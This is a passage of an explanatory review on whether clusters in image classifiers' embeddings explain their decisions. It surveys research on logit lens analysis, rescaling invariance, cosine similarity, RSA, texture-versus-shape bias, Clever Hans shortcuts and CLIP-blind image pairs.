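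*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) found shared weaknesses among classifiers without using embedding distances. Li used 20 classifiers to find the hardest way to match eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background, then tested other classifiers on new photographs. Those classifiers averaged 50.3% accuracy on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one. Most of the difference came from two combinations, airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Without those object and background labels, accuracy still fell, but the evidence was too weak to meet Li's criterion for transfer.

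### Object evidence that the answer leaves out

Class distance predicts that an airplane will be harder to recognise against some backgrounds than others, but it doesn't explain what goes wrong inside the network. To investigate that, Bersch and colleagues studied ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides each picture into 196 patches. The network keeps a list of numbers for each patch and one extra list, called the CLS token. The CLS token gathers information from the patches and supplies the final embedding.

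They applied the head to each patch's numbers as well as to the CLS token, a technique known as the logit lens. This gives a provisional prediction for each patch and shows how the predictions change from layer to layer. When the network's answer was wrong, they called the error found-but-lost if the prediction for at least 20 patches ended up being the pasted object, and no-detection otherwise.

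ViT-B/16 classified 57.2% of 75,000 composite images correctly. Another 14.1% were found-but-lost cases, in which many patches matched the object's class but the classifier still got the image wrong. These made up about a third of all its errors. On average, about 54 patches matched the object's class by the end in these cases, compared with 142 in clear successes and fewer than four in no-detection cases. In the last layer, the patches moved further towards the object's class while the CLS token moved away from it.

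In 98.7% of found-but-lost cases, the correct class was among the network's top five answers, usually in second place. But most of the drop in accuracy as distance increased came from no-detection cases, in which few patches were classified as the object.

Bersch and colleagues then tested whether the lost evidence was recoverable. Their rule replaced the network's top answer with its second choice when three conditions held:

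- the two scores were less than 1 apart;
- in the second-to-last layer, the patches naming the second choice formed a tighter group than those naming the top answer, by more than one patch width on average;
- the distance between the two classes was above 0.5.

The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost cases and 428 other errors but made 456 correct answers wrong, for a net gain of 5.7 percentage points. Class distance helped, because without the third condition the rule made 953 correct answers wrong and corrected only 246 more found-but-lost cases.

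The 5.7-point gain is probably optimistic, because the team chose the thresholds on the same 75,000 composites. With the thresholds unchanged, four other transformers gained between 0.9 and 1.9 points. In the smallest, ViT-S/16, the rule made more correct answers wrong than it fixed found-but-lost cases, and the net result was positive only because of its other corrections. The rule changes the answer afterwards, using information from inside the network. It shows that useful evidence was available, but not why the CLS token didn't use it, and Bersch and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

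Class distance therefore predicts average accuracy and, more loosely, the likely direction of an error. The composites show that changing the background changes the classifier's answer, but they do not test whether class distance causes that change, because a background from a more distant class also differs in its colours, textures and objects. Testing this would require changing the distance while keeping the pictures the same.

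### Moving the embedding

Moving an embedding far enough in the right direction changes the label, as it did in the four-picture classifier. An experiment can show how far the embedding has to move and whether it ends up among real examples of the new class.

In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) attached linear heads to several fixed feature extractors. They moved each embedding in small steps towards the second-choice class and counted how often the label changed within a set distance. On handwritten digits, two networks with accuracies about one percentage point apart differed by 65 points in how often their labels changed. On chest X-rays, a similarly matched pair differed by 27 points.

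They then kept the embeddings fixed and retrained only the head, with different starting weights and different penalties on large weights. Accuracy barely changed, but the labels flipped more easily with some heads than with others. The clusters were the same for every head, so clusters alone don't determine how close a picture is to being misclassified.

Some of the moved embeddings also crossed into a new class's region without coming near any real examples of that class. The head still assigns them the new label, because it gives that label to any point on that side of the boundary. Being close to other pictures of the class therefore doesn't explain the labels of these points.

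More selective changes can have the effects that the features' names suggest. *SALVE* (2025) weakened selected features in a vision transformer, which then stopped recognising one class but kept its accuracy on the others. Some classes were harder to suppress, possibly because other features also contributed to their scores. *Fisher-IRG* (2026) replaced part of ViT-B/16's representation of one photograph with the corresponding part from another. The output changed more when the two photographs had different meanings than when they had the same meaning.

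*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) gives one example of such an edit changing a label. A network had classified a photograph as "driveway" with 69% confidence. Without changing any pixels, the researchers removed the building from the network's internal representation and added an airplane. The network then classified the photograph as "runway" with 57% confidence.

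The largest set of measured swaps comes from models that answer questions about pictures in words, so it is only indirect evidence about classifiers. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found a direction for each of six colours. To turn red into blue, they measured how far each part of the picture's representation extended in the red direction, removed that amount, and added the same amount in the blue direction. They tried 300 swaps on 60 real photographs and asked three models to name the object's colour.

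The models output the new colour in 84.7% to 95.7% of trials when the directions came from averages of pictures of each colour. With directions from linear classifiers trained to detect each colour, the rate was 61.1% in one model and 3.7% in the other two. A direction that separates two groups well may therefore have little effect on the model's answer.

Closeness also predicted some errors in these models. When Savietto and colleagues asked whether a picture contained, for example, a purple heart, accuracy was lower when the most similar other shape was closer to the target in the models' representations. The correlations between similarity and accuracy ranged from −0.69 to −0.97, but these are for groups of trials and would be weaker for individual answers. In a second task, the models had to pick the colour most like a given one. Distances between the colour directions predicted the models'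 confidence better than distances on a standard colour wheel did, but both measures correctly predicted about the same share of the models' choices, roughly 70% to 75%.

The swaps are better evidence of cause than a cluster on a map, because changing the colour direction usually changed the answer as expected. But they start from a representation in which the model has already encoded the colour. Savietto and colleagues acknowledge that they only describe what the representations look like, and that explaining how the model computes them would require tracing the circuits involved.

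## Can classifiers give the same answers with different clusters?

A classifier's answers come from the embedding and the head together, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. Let Q be any invertible table of numbers, meaning that another table, Q⁻¹, undoes its effect. If we multiply every embedding h by Q and replace the head's weights W with WQ⁻¹, then

(WQ⁻¹)(Qh) + b = Wh + b

and every class keeps exactly the same score for every possible picture. This holds however complicated the feature extractor is, because Q can simply be one more step at its end. The distances between embeddings, however, can change a great deal.

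### The cat moves next to the car

In the four-picture classifier, Q could be diag(0.1, 10), which divides the first entry of each embedding by 10 and multiplies the second by 10. Scaling the head's weights the opposite way compensates for this and changes the cat's class vector from (0.5, 2) to (5, 0.2). The cat picture's score for "cat" is now 1 × 5 + 10 × 0.2 = 7, as before.

| Picture | Original embedding | Rescaled embedding | Distance from cat, original | Distance from cat, rescaled | Cat picture's score for this class, both versions |
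|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (10, 1) | (1, 10) | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| dog | (10, −1) | (1, −10) | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| car | (−10, 1) | (−1, 10) | 20 | 2 | −3 |
| lorry | (−10, −1) | (−1, −10) | 20.1 | 20.1 | −7 |

The cat's nearest neighbour is now the car. The silhouette scores have also swapped, with −0.45 for dividing the pictures into animals and vehicles and 0.90 for pairing the cat with the car and the dog with the lorry. A different Q, with rows (0.1, −1) and (0, 0.1), puts the lorry 0.2 from the cat, and the dog and the car about 2 from it. Changing Q can therefore pair the four pictures in all three possible ways without changing the classifier's scores.

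Suppose someone explains the label "cat" by saying that the picture's embedding is close to another animal's. That explanation is true of the original classifier but false of the rescaled one, although both give identical outputs for every picture.

The distance to a mistake also depends on Q. Rescaling changes the cat's distance from a tie with "dog" from 1 to 10, and its distance from a tie with "car" from 10 to 1. In each version, editing the embedding changes the classifier's output as the distances predict, so both accounts pass the cause test at that level, even though they give different answers about which class the cat is close to. The nearest-centroid rule does better because it matches the head in both of these versions. It can fail under the other Q, where an original embedding of (1, 3), which the head labels "cat", lands nearest to the car's centroid.

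In a real classifier, much of the embedding can change without affecting the probabilities, even if the head stays the same. Calvin University's flower classifier has embeddings with 1,280 entries but only five class vectors. The differences between five vectors span at most four directions, so moving an embedding along any of the other 1,276 doesn't change the probabilities. An embedding map uses all 1,280 entries and doesn't show how much of the clustering lies in directions that don't affect the probabilities.

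### Cosine similarity has the same problem

Rescaling also changes cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of embeddings but depends on their directions. Stretching one entry more than another changes those directions. In the rescaled classifier, the cosine between cat and dog is −0.98, and between cat and car it is 0.98.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) examines the problem in linear recommendation models. These models give each user and each item, such as a film, an embedding, and predict the user's interest in the item from the dot product of the two. Training determines the dot products, but whether it also determines the scale of each embedding entry depends on how it penalises large values.

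If the penalty applies only to the product of the model's two tables of weights, one can multiply an embedding dimension by any factor in one table and divide it by the same factor in the other. This changes the cosines between items but leaves the predictions and the penalty the same. If the model has as many embedding dimensions as items, one such scaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero. Penalising the user and item embeddings separately, much as weight decay does in a neural network, fixes the scale and makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

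They also ran a simulation in which they knew the true clusters. They sorted 1,000 artificial items into five clusters, generated choices by 20,000 users, and trained embeddings with 50 entries each. Three reasonable scalings of the same trained model gave very different tables of cosines, and some showed the true clusters much less clearly than others.

The proofs cover only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, because training may penalise their layers differently, but they did not test any. For text models, there is evidence that cosine reflects more than meaning. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (*Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, 2022) found that cosines between embeddings from the language model BERT understate how similar people judge frequent words to be, even after allowing for words with several meanings.

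Steck and colleagues suggest training the model on cosine similarity from the start, or comparing items in the model's original space instead of the embedding, because the arbitrary scale cancels out there. For a classifier, the nearest equivalent of the second remedy is to compare the full lists of scores. The cat picture's scores are (7, 3, −3, −7) and the dog picture's are (3, 7, −7, −3). The cat's scores are 8 away from the dog's and 20 away from the car's, so the cat is closer to the dog, and these distances are the same for every Q. But they describe the classifier's outputs, so they can hardly explain how it arrives at those outputs.

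### A hidden layer in the shape of an elephant

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) fully works out how much a network's embedding can vary while its answers stay fixed, for the two-layer linear network that Saxe and colleagues had used to study the order of learning. In this network, the hidden layer is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. Besides the freedom to choose Q, the hidden layer can carry information about the input that the task doesn't need, as long as W₂ ignores it or cancels it out.

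Braun and colleagues divide the networks with the lowest possible training error into four overlapping families. Each family has its own requirement about size, measured as a sum of squares.

| Family | What must be as small as possible, besides the training error | Do the training data fix the similarities in the hidden layer? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | nothing | no |
| Least-squares solutions | the overall map W₂W₁ | no |
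| Minimum representation-norm solutions | the hidden activations and W₂ | yes |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | W₁ and W₂ | yes |

To show how loose the first two families are, Braun and colleagues gave a network 16 items from a hierarchy of living things and objects. Each item had a random input vector, and its target was a list of 31 ones and zeros recording which branches of the hierarchy it belonged to. A pea, for instance, counted as alive, a plant and a vegetable. They found weights that solved the task perfectly and made the table of hidden activations, displayed as an image, form a picture of an elephant. The similarities between items in that hidden layer had a clear structure that came from the elephant and was unrelated to the hierarchy.

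In the two minimum-norm families, the hidden activations looked like random noise, but the similarities between items were fixed because solutions within each family could differ only by a rotation or reflection of the whole arrangement. For minimum representation-norm solutions, items closer together in the hierarchy were more similar. For minimum weight-norm solutions, the similarities reflected a mixture of the hierarchy and the random inputs.

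Networks with the same hidden layer can also give different answers. In the four-picture classifier, swapping the class vectors of cat and dog, and those of car and lorry, makes every answer wrong without changing the embeddings. A map of the embeddings coloured by true class would therefore look the same as before.

### Why trained networks don't usually draw elephants

Nobody finds an elephant in a network unless someone put it there, so Braun and colleagues asked what could push networks towards the families whose similarities reflect the task.

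Good performance on new data does not determine how the hidden layer clusters its inputs. Test error depends only on the overall map W₂W₁, and many different hidden layers give the same map. Robustness to input noise also depends only on this map. It favours a small map, which leads to the least-squares family, but that family still includes very different hidden layers.

Noise in the weights has a different effect. An error in W₁ passes through W₂, which amplifies it if its entries are large, and an error in W₂ multiplies the hidden activations, which do the same. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is

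(size of hidden activations + size of W₂ + a constant) / 2P

where P is the number of training items. Only the minimum representation-norm solutions make this as small as possible, so robustness to noise in the weights does force the hidden layer to reflect the task.

The four-picture classifier illustrates the effect of this requirement. Of all the versions that give the same scores, only one, not counting its rotations and reflections, has the smallest possible sum of squared entries across the four embeddings and four class vectors.

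| Version | Cat's embedding | Total of squares | Distance from cat to dog | Distance from cat to car | Silhouette score, animals and vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (10, 1) | 421 | 2 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Rescaled | (1, 10) | 504 | 20 | 2 | −0.45 |
| Smallest | (2.24, 1.41) | 56 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 0.42 |

In the smallest version, the dog is again the cat's nearest neighbour, though by a much narrower margin than in the original. The dog is nearest because the scores differ more between animals and vehicles than between cat and dog. If the scores differed equally between every pair of the four classes, as in neural collapse, the classes in the smallest version would be equally far apart.

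Braun and colleagues assume no particular training method, so their theorems don't show which family a trained network will reach. But they point out that methods that keep weights small would favour the task-specific families, and that ordinary training may do so even without an explicit penalty on large weights. Semantic clustering in such a network would be evidence about the task and about the pressure to keep weights small, but a classifier could be just as accurate without it.

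### Two features learned equally well, one of them visible

Even in a trained network with an orderly embedding, the most obvious clusters may correspond to only some of what the network computes. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to compute two unrelated features from a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the number of ones among four other entries was odd. The network had a separate output for each feature and learned to get both right every time on new lists.

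They then measured how much of the last hidden layer's total variance each feature explained, using linear regression to predict every hidden activation from that feature's value alone. In the four-picture embeddings, the difference between animals and vehicles explains 99% of the variance because it contributes 100 of the 101 squared units for each picture.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later article on the same experiment, puts the easy feature's share at over 50% and the hard feature's at about 5%. On a plot of the two directions with the most variance, the network's activations formed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature's two values were mixed in both clusters. Someone who saw just the plot could reasonably conclude that the network had learned only the easy feature.

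The hard feature did appear in the next direction, but training on additional easy features pushed it further down the list. t-SNE showed it somewhat better when there was only one easy feature. With enough easy features, the hard one became difficult to find on the t-SNE map too, while the easy ones still formed extremely clear clusters.

The hard feature's small share of variance doesn't mean it matters less. Lampinen and colleagues pushed the hidden activations along the direction for each feature. A push along the easy direction flipped all the easy answers and none of the hard ones. A push along the hard direction did the reverse unless it was extremely large, and flipping the hard answers took a smaller push than flipping the easy ones. The small difference between cat and dog in the original four-picture classifier works the same way.

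Two causes explain most of the imbalance. First, the network learns the easy feature earlier, and that feature's share of the variance keeps growing long after it has been learned. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Second, a complicated feature can be represented in more ways, which spreads its variance over directions that a simple regression misses. Training on the hard feature first and also counting every pattern of its four inputs eliminated the gap. Frequency matters too. A feature present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them.

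The easy feature also illustrates why embedding maps need an untrained baseline. A linear classifier could decode it from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy before the network was trained.

### What a high RSA score can hide

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares tables of distances, so it has the same problems. Rescaling the four-picture classifier lowers its RSA correlation with the hypothetical volunteer's ratings from above 0.99 to −0.49 without changing its answers.

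Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare networks trained on different combinations of features. A network that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard task did not look particularly similar even to each other, and in some cases looked more like networks that computed only easy features. The 2024 paper reports much the same pattern with cosine distance instead of straight-line distance.

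High RSA scores can also come from the choice of pictures. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) compares two artificial systems that process the same inputs differently. In one, the similarity between two items depends on the straight-line distance between their inputs, and in the other it depends only on the angle between them. These two measures happened to agree for a set of birds and bicycles, so the RSA score was high. The score was low for a set of dogs and airplanes, where the measures did not agree, although neither system had changed.

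For example, groups of inputs around (3, 0) and (0, 3) are far apart in both straight-line distance and angle. Groups around (1, 1) and (4, 4) are 4.2 apart in a straight line but lie in the same direction from the origin, so a system that compares only angles treats them as identical.

The inputs and similarity functions in this demonstration are artificial, but Dujmović and colleagues argue that the problem is likely in practice because common image datasets have hierarchical categories. For instance, if one network responds to an animal's shape and another to the grass behind it, the two could get a high score simply because both separate animals from vehicles. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, a 2024 workshop paper by the same team, recommends changing the images experimentally so that such features no longer occur together.

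The choice of similarity measure is also a problem. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) argues that different measures match up different mechanisms in networks and brains, and that RSA cannot determine which of them matters for recognising objects. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) proposes comparing only what is relevant to the task. In its simulation, RSA soon stopped detecting increases in task-relevant similarity because task-irrelevant similarity masked them.

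RSA can still be useful. Lampinen and colleagues note that the networks that computed both features resembled the easy-only networks partly because they shared a computation. When Braun and colleagues ran random walks through their families of solutions, RSA gave stable results if both networks came from the minimum-norm families, but it fluctuated unpredictably for the families with more freedom, even between networks that computed the same function. A high score is therefore easier to interpret when there is independent reason to think that training fixed the geometry.

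### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption is an extreme example of how little a computation's intermediate steps need to resemble what it computes. It lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting them, producing an encrypted result. Decrypting that result gives the same answer as the ordinary calculation.

A toy cipher shows how multiplying encrypted numbers can give the right answer. It encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33, so 2, 3 and 4 become 8, 27 and 31. Multiplying the encrypted forms of 2 and 4 gives 8 × 31 = 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. Raising 17 to the seventh power and again keeping the remainder decrypts it to 8, the correct product. The encryption doesn't preserve the even spacing of 2, 3 and 4, since 27 is not halfway between 8 and 31. Fully homomorphic schemes allow both addition and multiplication,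 so a computer can carry out any calculation made up of those steps on encrypted numbers. They are also designed so that nobody without the key can find patterns in the encrypted numbers.

Lampinen and colleagues use the example to argue that a system can compute systematically with features that no straightforward analysis of its activity would find. A classifier run this way could, in principle, give its usual answers while a map of its encrypted embeddings showed no clusters. They note that such schemes are too slow for many practical purposes, which may be a clue to why ordinary networks have simpler representations. The example shows that readable clusters aren't necessary for correct answers, but it gives no reason to think that image classifiers have features hidden like this.

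### From small networks to trained image classifiers

The rescaling argument applies exactly to trained image classifiers because it needs only a linear head. But it shows only which classifiers could exist, and the ones training produces aren't a random sample of those. Bersch and colleagues found that the distances between one network's class vectors predicted other networks' errors nearly as well as those networks' own distances did, which would be surprising if each network's Q were arbitrary.

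Braun and colleagues tested whether their conclusions extend to a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units, trained on handwritten digits. Ordinary training from small weights produced a hidden layer whose similarities followed the digit classes. They then altered the weights until the activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image. This does not guarantee that the scores stayed the same, or that the labels of other images did.

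They also made changes that leave every output unchanged, such as adding hidden units that the next layer ignores, or multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. After these changes, the similarities no longer reflected the task. As in the linear theory, the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the original when noise disturbed their weights. Nonlinear networks can therefore give the same outputs with different similarities, but in this experiment it took deliberate changes to make that happen.

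The imbalance between easy and hard features arises in ordinary training, so it is a more immediate concern. Lampinen and colleagues found it in image networks too, though its direction varied. They trained networks to classify the colour, texture and shape of objects in artificial pictures. In plain convolutional networks, colour took up the most variance, as expected of the easiest feature. In ResNets, whose connections let information skip layers, shape took up the most, even though these networks also learned colour first. Both biases were weaker in the last hidden layer than in the layer before it, and they almost vanished there when each picture had three objects and each question had only two possible answers.

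The exact shares of variance won't transfer to ordinary classifiers, which have to combine all their evidence into one choice of class, whereas these networks had separate outputs for each feature. Lampinen and colleagues cite a more realistic study by Fel and colleagues (2024) of ResNets trained on ImageNet. Simpler features tended to appear earlier in training and to matter more to the networks' decisions, but complex features also influenced those decisions. A map dominated by simple features could therefore be a fair guide to many of a classifier's decisions but not to the rest.

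The most direct evidence on how much clusters vary between real image classifiers comes from retraining. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) reports ResNet-18 classifiers that performed similarly on CIFAR-10 but had highly dissimilar embeddings. Images with the same label clustered together every time, and some pairs of classes, such as truck and automobile, were always neighbours. The embeddings had only two dimensions instead of the usual 512, so the arrangement of the ten classes may have varied more than it normally would. In a separate test on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations. Before drawing conclusions from which classes are neighbours, researchers can train the classifier several times and keep only the neighbours that recur.

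## Do images that lie close together share the content a person sees?

Some images stay close together in a network's embedding however often researchers retrain it. The network must be responding to something these images share, but it may not be what a person notices. Two photographs of horses, for example, may also share a meadow, a saddle or a photographer's watermark. Experiments that separate these cues can show which of them leads the network to place the images close together.

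### A cat with an elephant's skin

For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface of another. The best known has a tabby cat's outline and an elephant's wrinkled skin. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and none of its top three guesses was a cat.

The full test used 1,280 such blends, made from 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures in 16 categories. All four networks in the test had classified every source picture correctly. People saw each blend for 0.3 seconds and then picked a category. Of their answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. The share was 42.9% for AlexNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

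This experiment measured labels and did not measure distances between embeddings. But if the head labels the cat "elephant", the picture's embedding must lie on the elephant side of the boundary between the two classes, so the picture might well appear among the elephants on an embedding map.

Small patches can be enough to classify ordinary photographs too. Geirhos and colleagues also tested BagNets, networks that collect evidence from small patches and cannot use long-range relations between them. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, it reached 86.4%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Such a network could have separate clusters for horses and cars without representing the outline of either.

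The same network design can also learn to use shape. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a clue to the class, and trained a new ResNet-50 on these images. Its share of shape answers was 81%, compared with 22% for the original network. Without further training, it reached 82.6% top-five accuracy on ordinary photographs. The two networks are a real counterpart to the hypothetical pair of feature extractors, one responding to an animal's shape and the other to the grass under it.

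### Is it really texture?

Two recent studies dispute how Geirhos and colleagues interpreted the test. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the blends don't contain two recognisable cues. They asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. For the blends, agreement was 0.73 on shapes but only 0.29 on textures.

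The percentages also leave out how often a network recognises neither the shape nor the texture. A network that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same shape share, 80%, as one that identifies 80% and 20%. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all the ImageNet classes, the average network named the shape in 4% of the blends, the texture in 21%, and neither in about three-quarters.

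Kim and colleagues made a replacement set of 6,000 images, on which convolutional networks averaged 46% for shape and 63% for texture. But the shape images show things like clocks and hourglasses, while the texture images show things like strawberries and brain coral, so the difference could partly reflect which classes are easier.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened one cue at a time instead of putting two in conflict. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares. A 6-by-6 grid disrupted local shape as well, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. They tested twenty people and twelve networks using 800 photographs. The table shows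 how much of their original accuracy some of them kept.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

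Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training greatly reduces this dependence. But in their own measurements, at nearly the same settings, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet. The contrast between 28% and 80% therefore exaggerates, by an unknown amount, how much more the networks depend on local shape than on texture.

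On either interpretation, an older convolutional network relies heavily on small-scale detail, so two neighbours in its embedding may share fur or the edge of an ear but little of the animal's overall shape. Newer networks are closer to people on this test, and CLIP nearly matches people. Burgert and colleagues also found that the features a network relies on vary with subject matter. The same ResNet-50 design depended more on colour when trained on medical images, and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images, than when trained on everyday photographs.

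### Horses with watermarks

Clever Hans was a horse that became famous around 1900 for seeming able to count, but he was reacting to the people around him. Researchers now use his name for a classifier that gives right answers for the wrong reason. The standard example comes from the PASCAL VOC image contest. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers collected their photographs automatically from Flickr, where pictures of horses very often had a copyright watermark, and the winning classifier used such accidental cues. It did well on the contest's test photographs because they came from the same source, but pictures of horses from elsewhere don't have the watermark.

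*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes a way to find such cues without knowing what to look for. The method, SpRAy, makes a heat map of the pixels that contributed to the classifier's answer for each photograph, then groups similar heat maps. For "horse" it found four groups. In one, the classifier used the horse and its rider, and in another it used wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones, it used the watermark. A map coloured by class would have given all four groups the same colour.

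The same problem can arise before anyone trains a classifier. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied why feature extractors trained without class labels placed particular pictures close together. Their method, BiLRP, divides the similarity between two embeddings among pairs of patches, one from each picture.

The method starts from the dot product, which has one term for each entry. In the four-picture classifier, the cat and dog embeddings have a dot product of 10 × 10 + 1 × (−1) = 99, of which the first entry contributes 100. Suppose three-quarters of the cat's first entry comes from its ears and a quarter from the background, while the dog's is split evenly between the two. Multiplying the shares assigns 3/8 of the 100, or 37.5, to the two pairs of ears and 1/8, or 12.5, to the two backgrounds. The other 50 goes to pairings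 of one picture's ears with the other's background. The method finds the shares by working backwards through the network, dividing each unit's value among the units that fed into it in proportion to their contributions.

Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. They had trained a classifier on its embeddings to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from two collections, and it reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. BiLRP showed that two COVID-positive X-rays had similar embeddings largely because both had writing on them. One collection, from the US National Institutes of Health, contained only negative X-rays, and the classifier labelled them all correctly. In the other, it wrongly labelled 10 of the 25 negative X-rays (40%) as positive. The overall accuracy hid this high error rate, though the rate is a rough estimate because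 the sample is so small.

They found similar effects in general-purpose extractors. CLIP treated two garbage trucks as similar partly because both photographs had a logo in the corner. Similarity between pictures of fish often came from people in the photographs. The table shows how well linear classifiers trained on the embeddings distinguished 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish, first on the original test pictures and then on pictures where the accidental cue no longer helped. SimCLR, like Barlow Twins, learns without labels by giving altered copies of the same picture similar embeddings.

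| Feature extractor | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added to all | Fish, original | Fish, only pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The BiLRP diagrams cover only a few chosen pairs, so these drops in accuracy are stronger evidence. The drops also differ between extractors in ways that fit the training methods. Text, logos and faces help CLIP match a picture with its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn from different crops of one photograph, and a person in the middle tends to appear in both crops.

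Kauffmann and colleagues then tested the cause for the trucks by removing the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most strongly to text. Accuracy on pictures with added logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original pictures stayed the same. The embeddings had evidently already contained enough information about the trucks.

An embedding can also contain an unwanted cue that does not show up on a map. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) reports that every model it tested did worse on X-rays without a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. This suggests that the models were partly detecting the treatment. The paper also reports that patients' sensitive attributes could be predicted from the embeddings. Like the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' small network, these attributes were not visible in PCA plots.

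### Different pictures in nearly the same place

Photographs that look clearly different to people can have nearly the same embedding. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two large image collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called them CLIP-blind pairs. The researchers inspected the pairs and wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of them, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly.

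They sorted the differences into nine kinds, including direction, number, viewpoint and written text, and tested ten CLIP-type models on 15 pairs of each kind. A model had to match two pictures with two descriptions, and guessing would succeed for 25% of pairs. The original CLIP scored 19.3%. The best model scored 39.3%, and one with about twelve times as many weights as the original scored 33.3%. Larger models and more training data clearly helped only with colour and appearance, and with an object's state. A single pair changes a model's score for that kind by almost 7 points, so small differences between models on one kind mean little.

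In *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (2024), people picked out further pairs that looked significantly different despite CLIP cosines between 0.96 and 0.99. The effect therefore doesn't depend on using DINOv2 as the standard. Both studies searched for extreme cases, so neither shows how common such pairs are.

A classifier can still distinguish two pictures whose embeddings have a cosine of 0.95. The cat and dog in the four-picture example have a cosine of 0.98, and the head separates them easily. Some of this closeness is desirable. A classifier that only has to recognise dogs should give the same answer whichever way the dog is facing, and one way to achieve this is to give pictures of the dog facing different ways similar embeddings. Pictures with similar embeddings therefore don't necessarily look alike.

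In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) investigated whether the missing details are lost altogether. They compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions in words and uses CLIP's image encoder with its weights unchanged. One test used pairs of photographs that differ only in, for example, whether a mug is to the left or right of a plate. CLIP matched both photographs with the right caption in 1.9% of pairs, and LLaVA-1.5 did so in 93.2%. CLIP chose the right caption for 49% of the individual photographs, so it nearly always chose the same caption for both photographs in a pair. The gap was smaller on the questions about CLIP-blind pairs, where CLIP scored 14% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 36%.

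The details were in the encoder's separate outputs for 576 patches. LLaVA-1.5 uses all of these, while CLIP's similarity score uses only the summary in the CLS token. Li and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 in two versions. The version given the patch outputs answered 68.9% of the left–right pairs correctly, and the version given only the CLS token answered 8.7% correctly. So the encoder's output includes the mug's position, but the summary contains little of that information in a usable form. Bersch and colleagues' found-but-lost errors are similar, in that many patches matched the right class but the final answer didn't.

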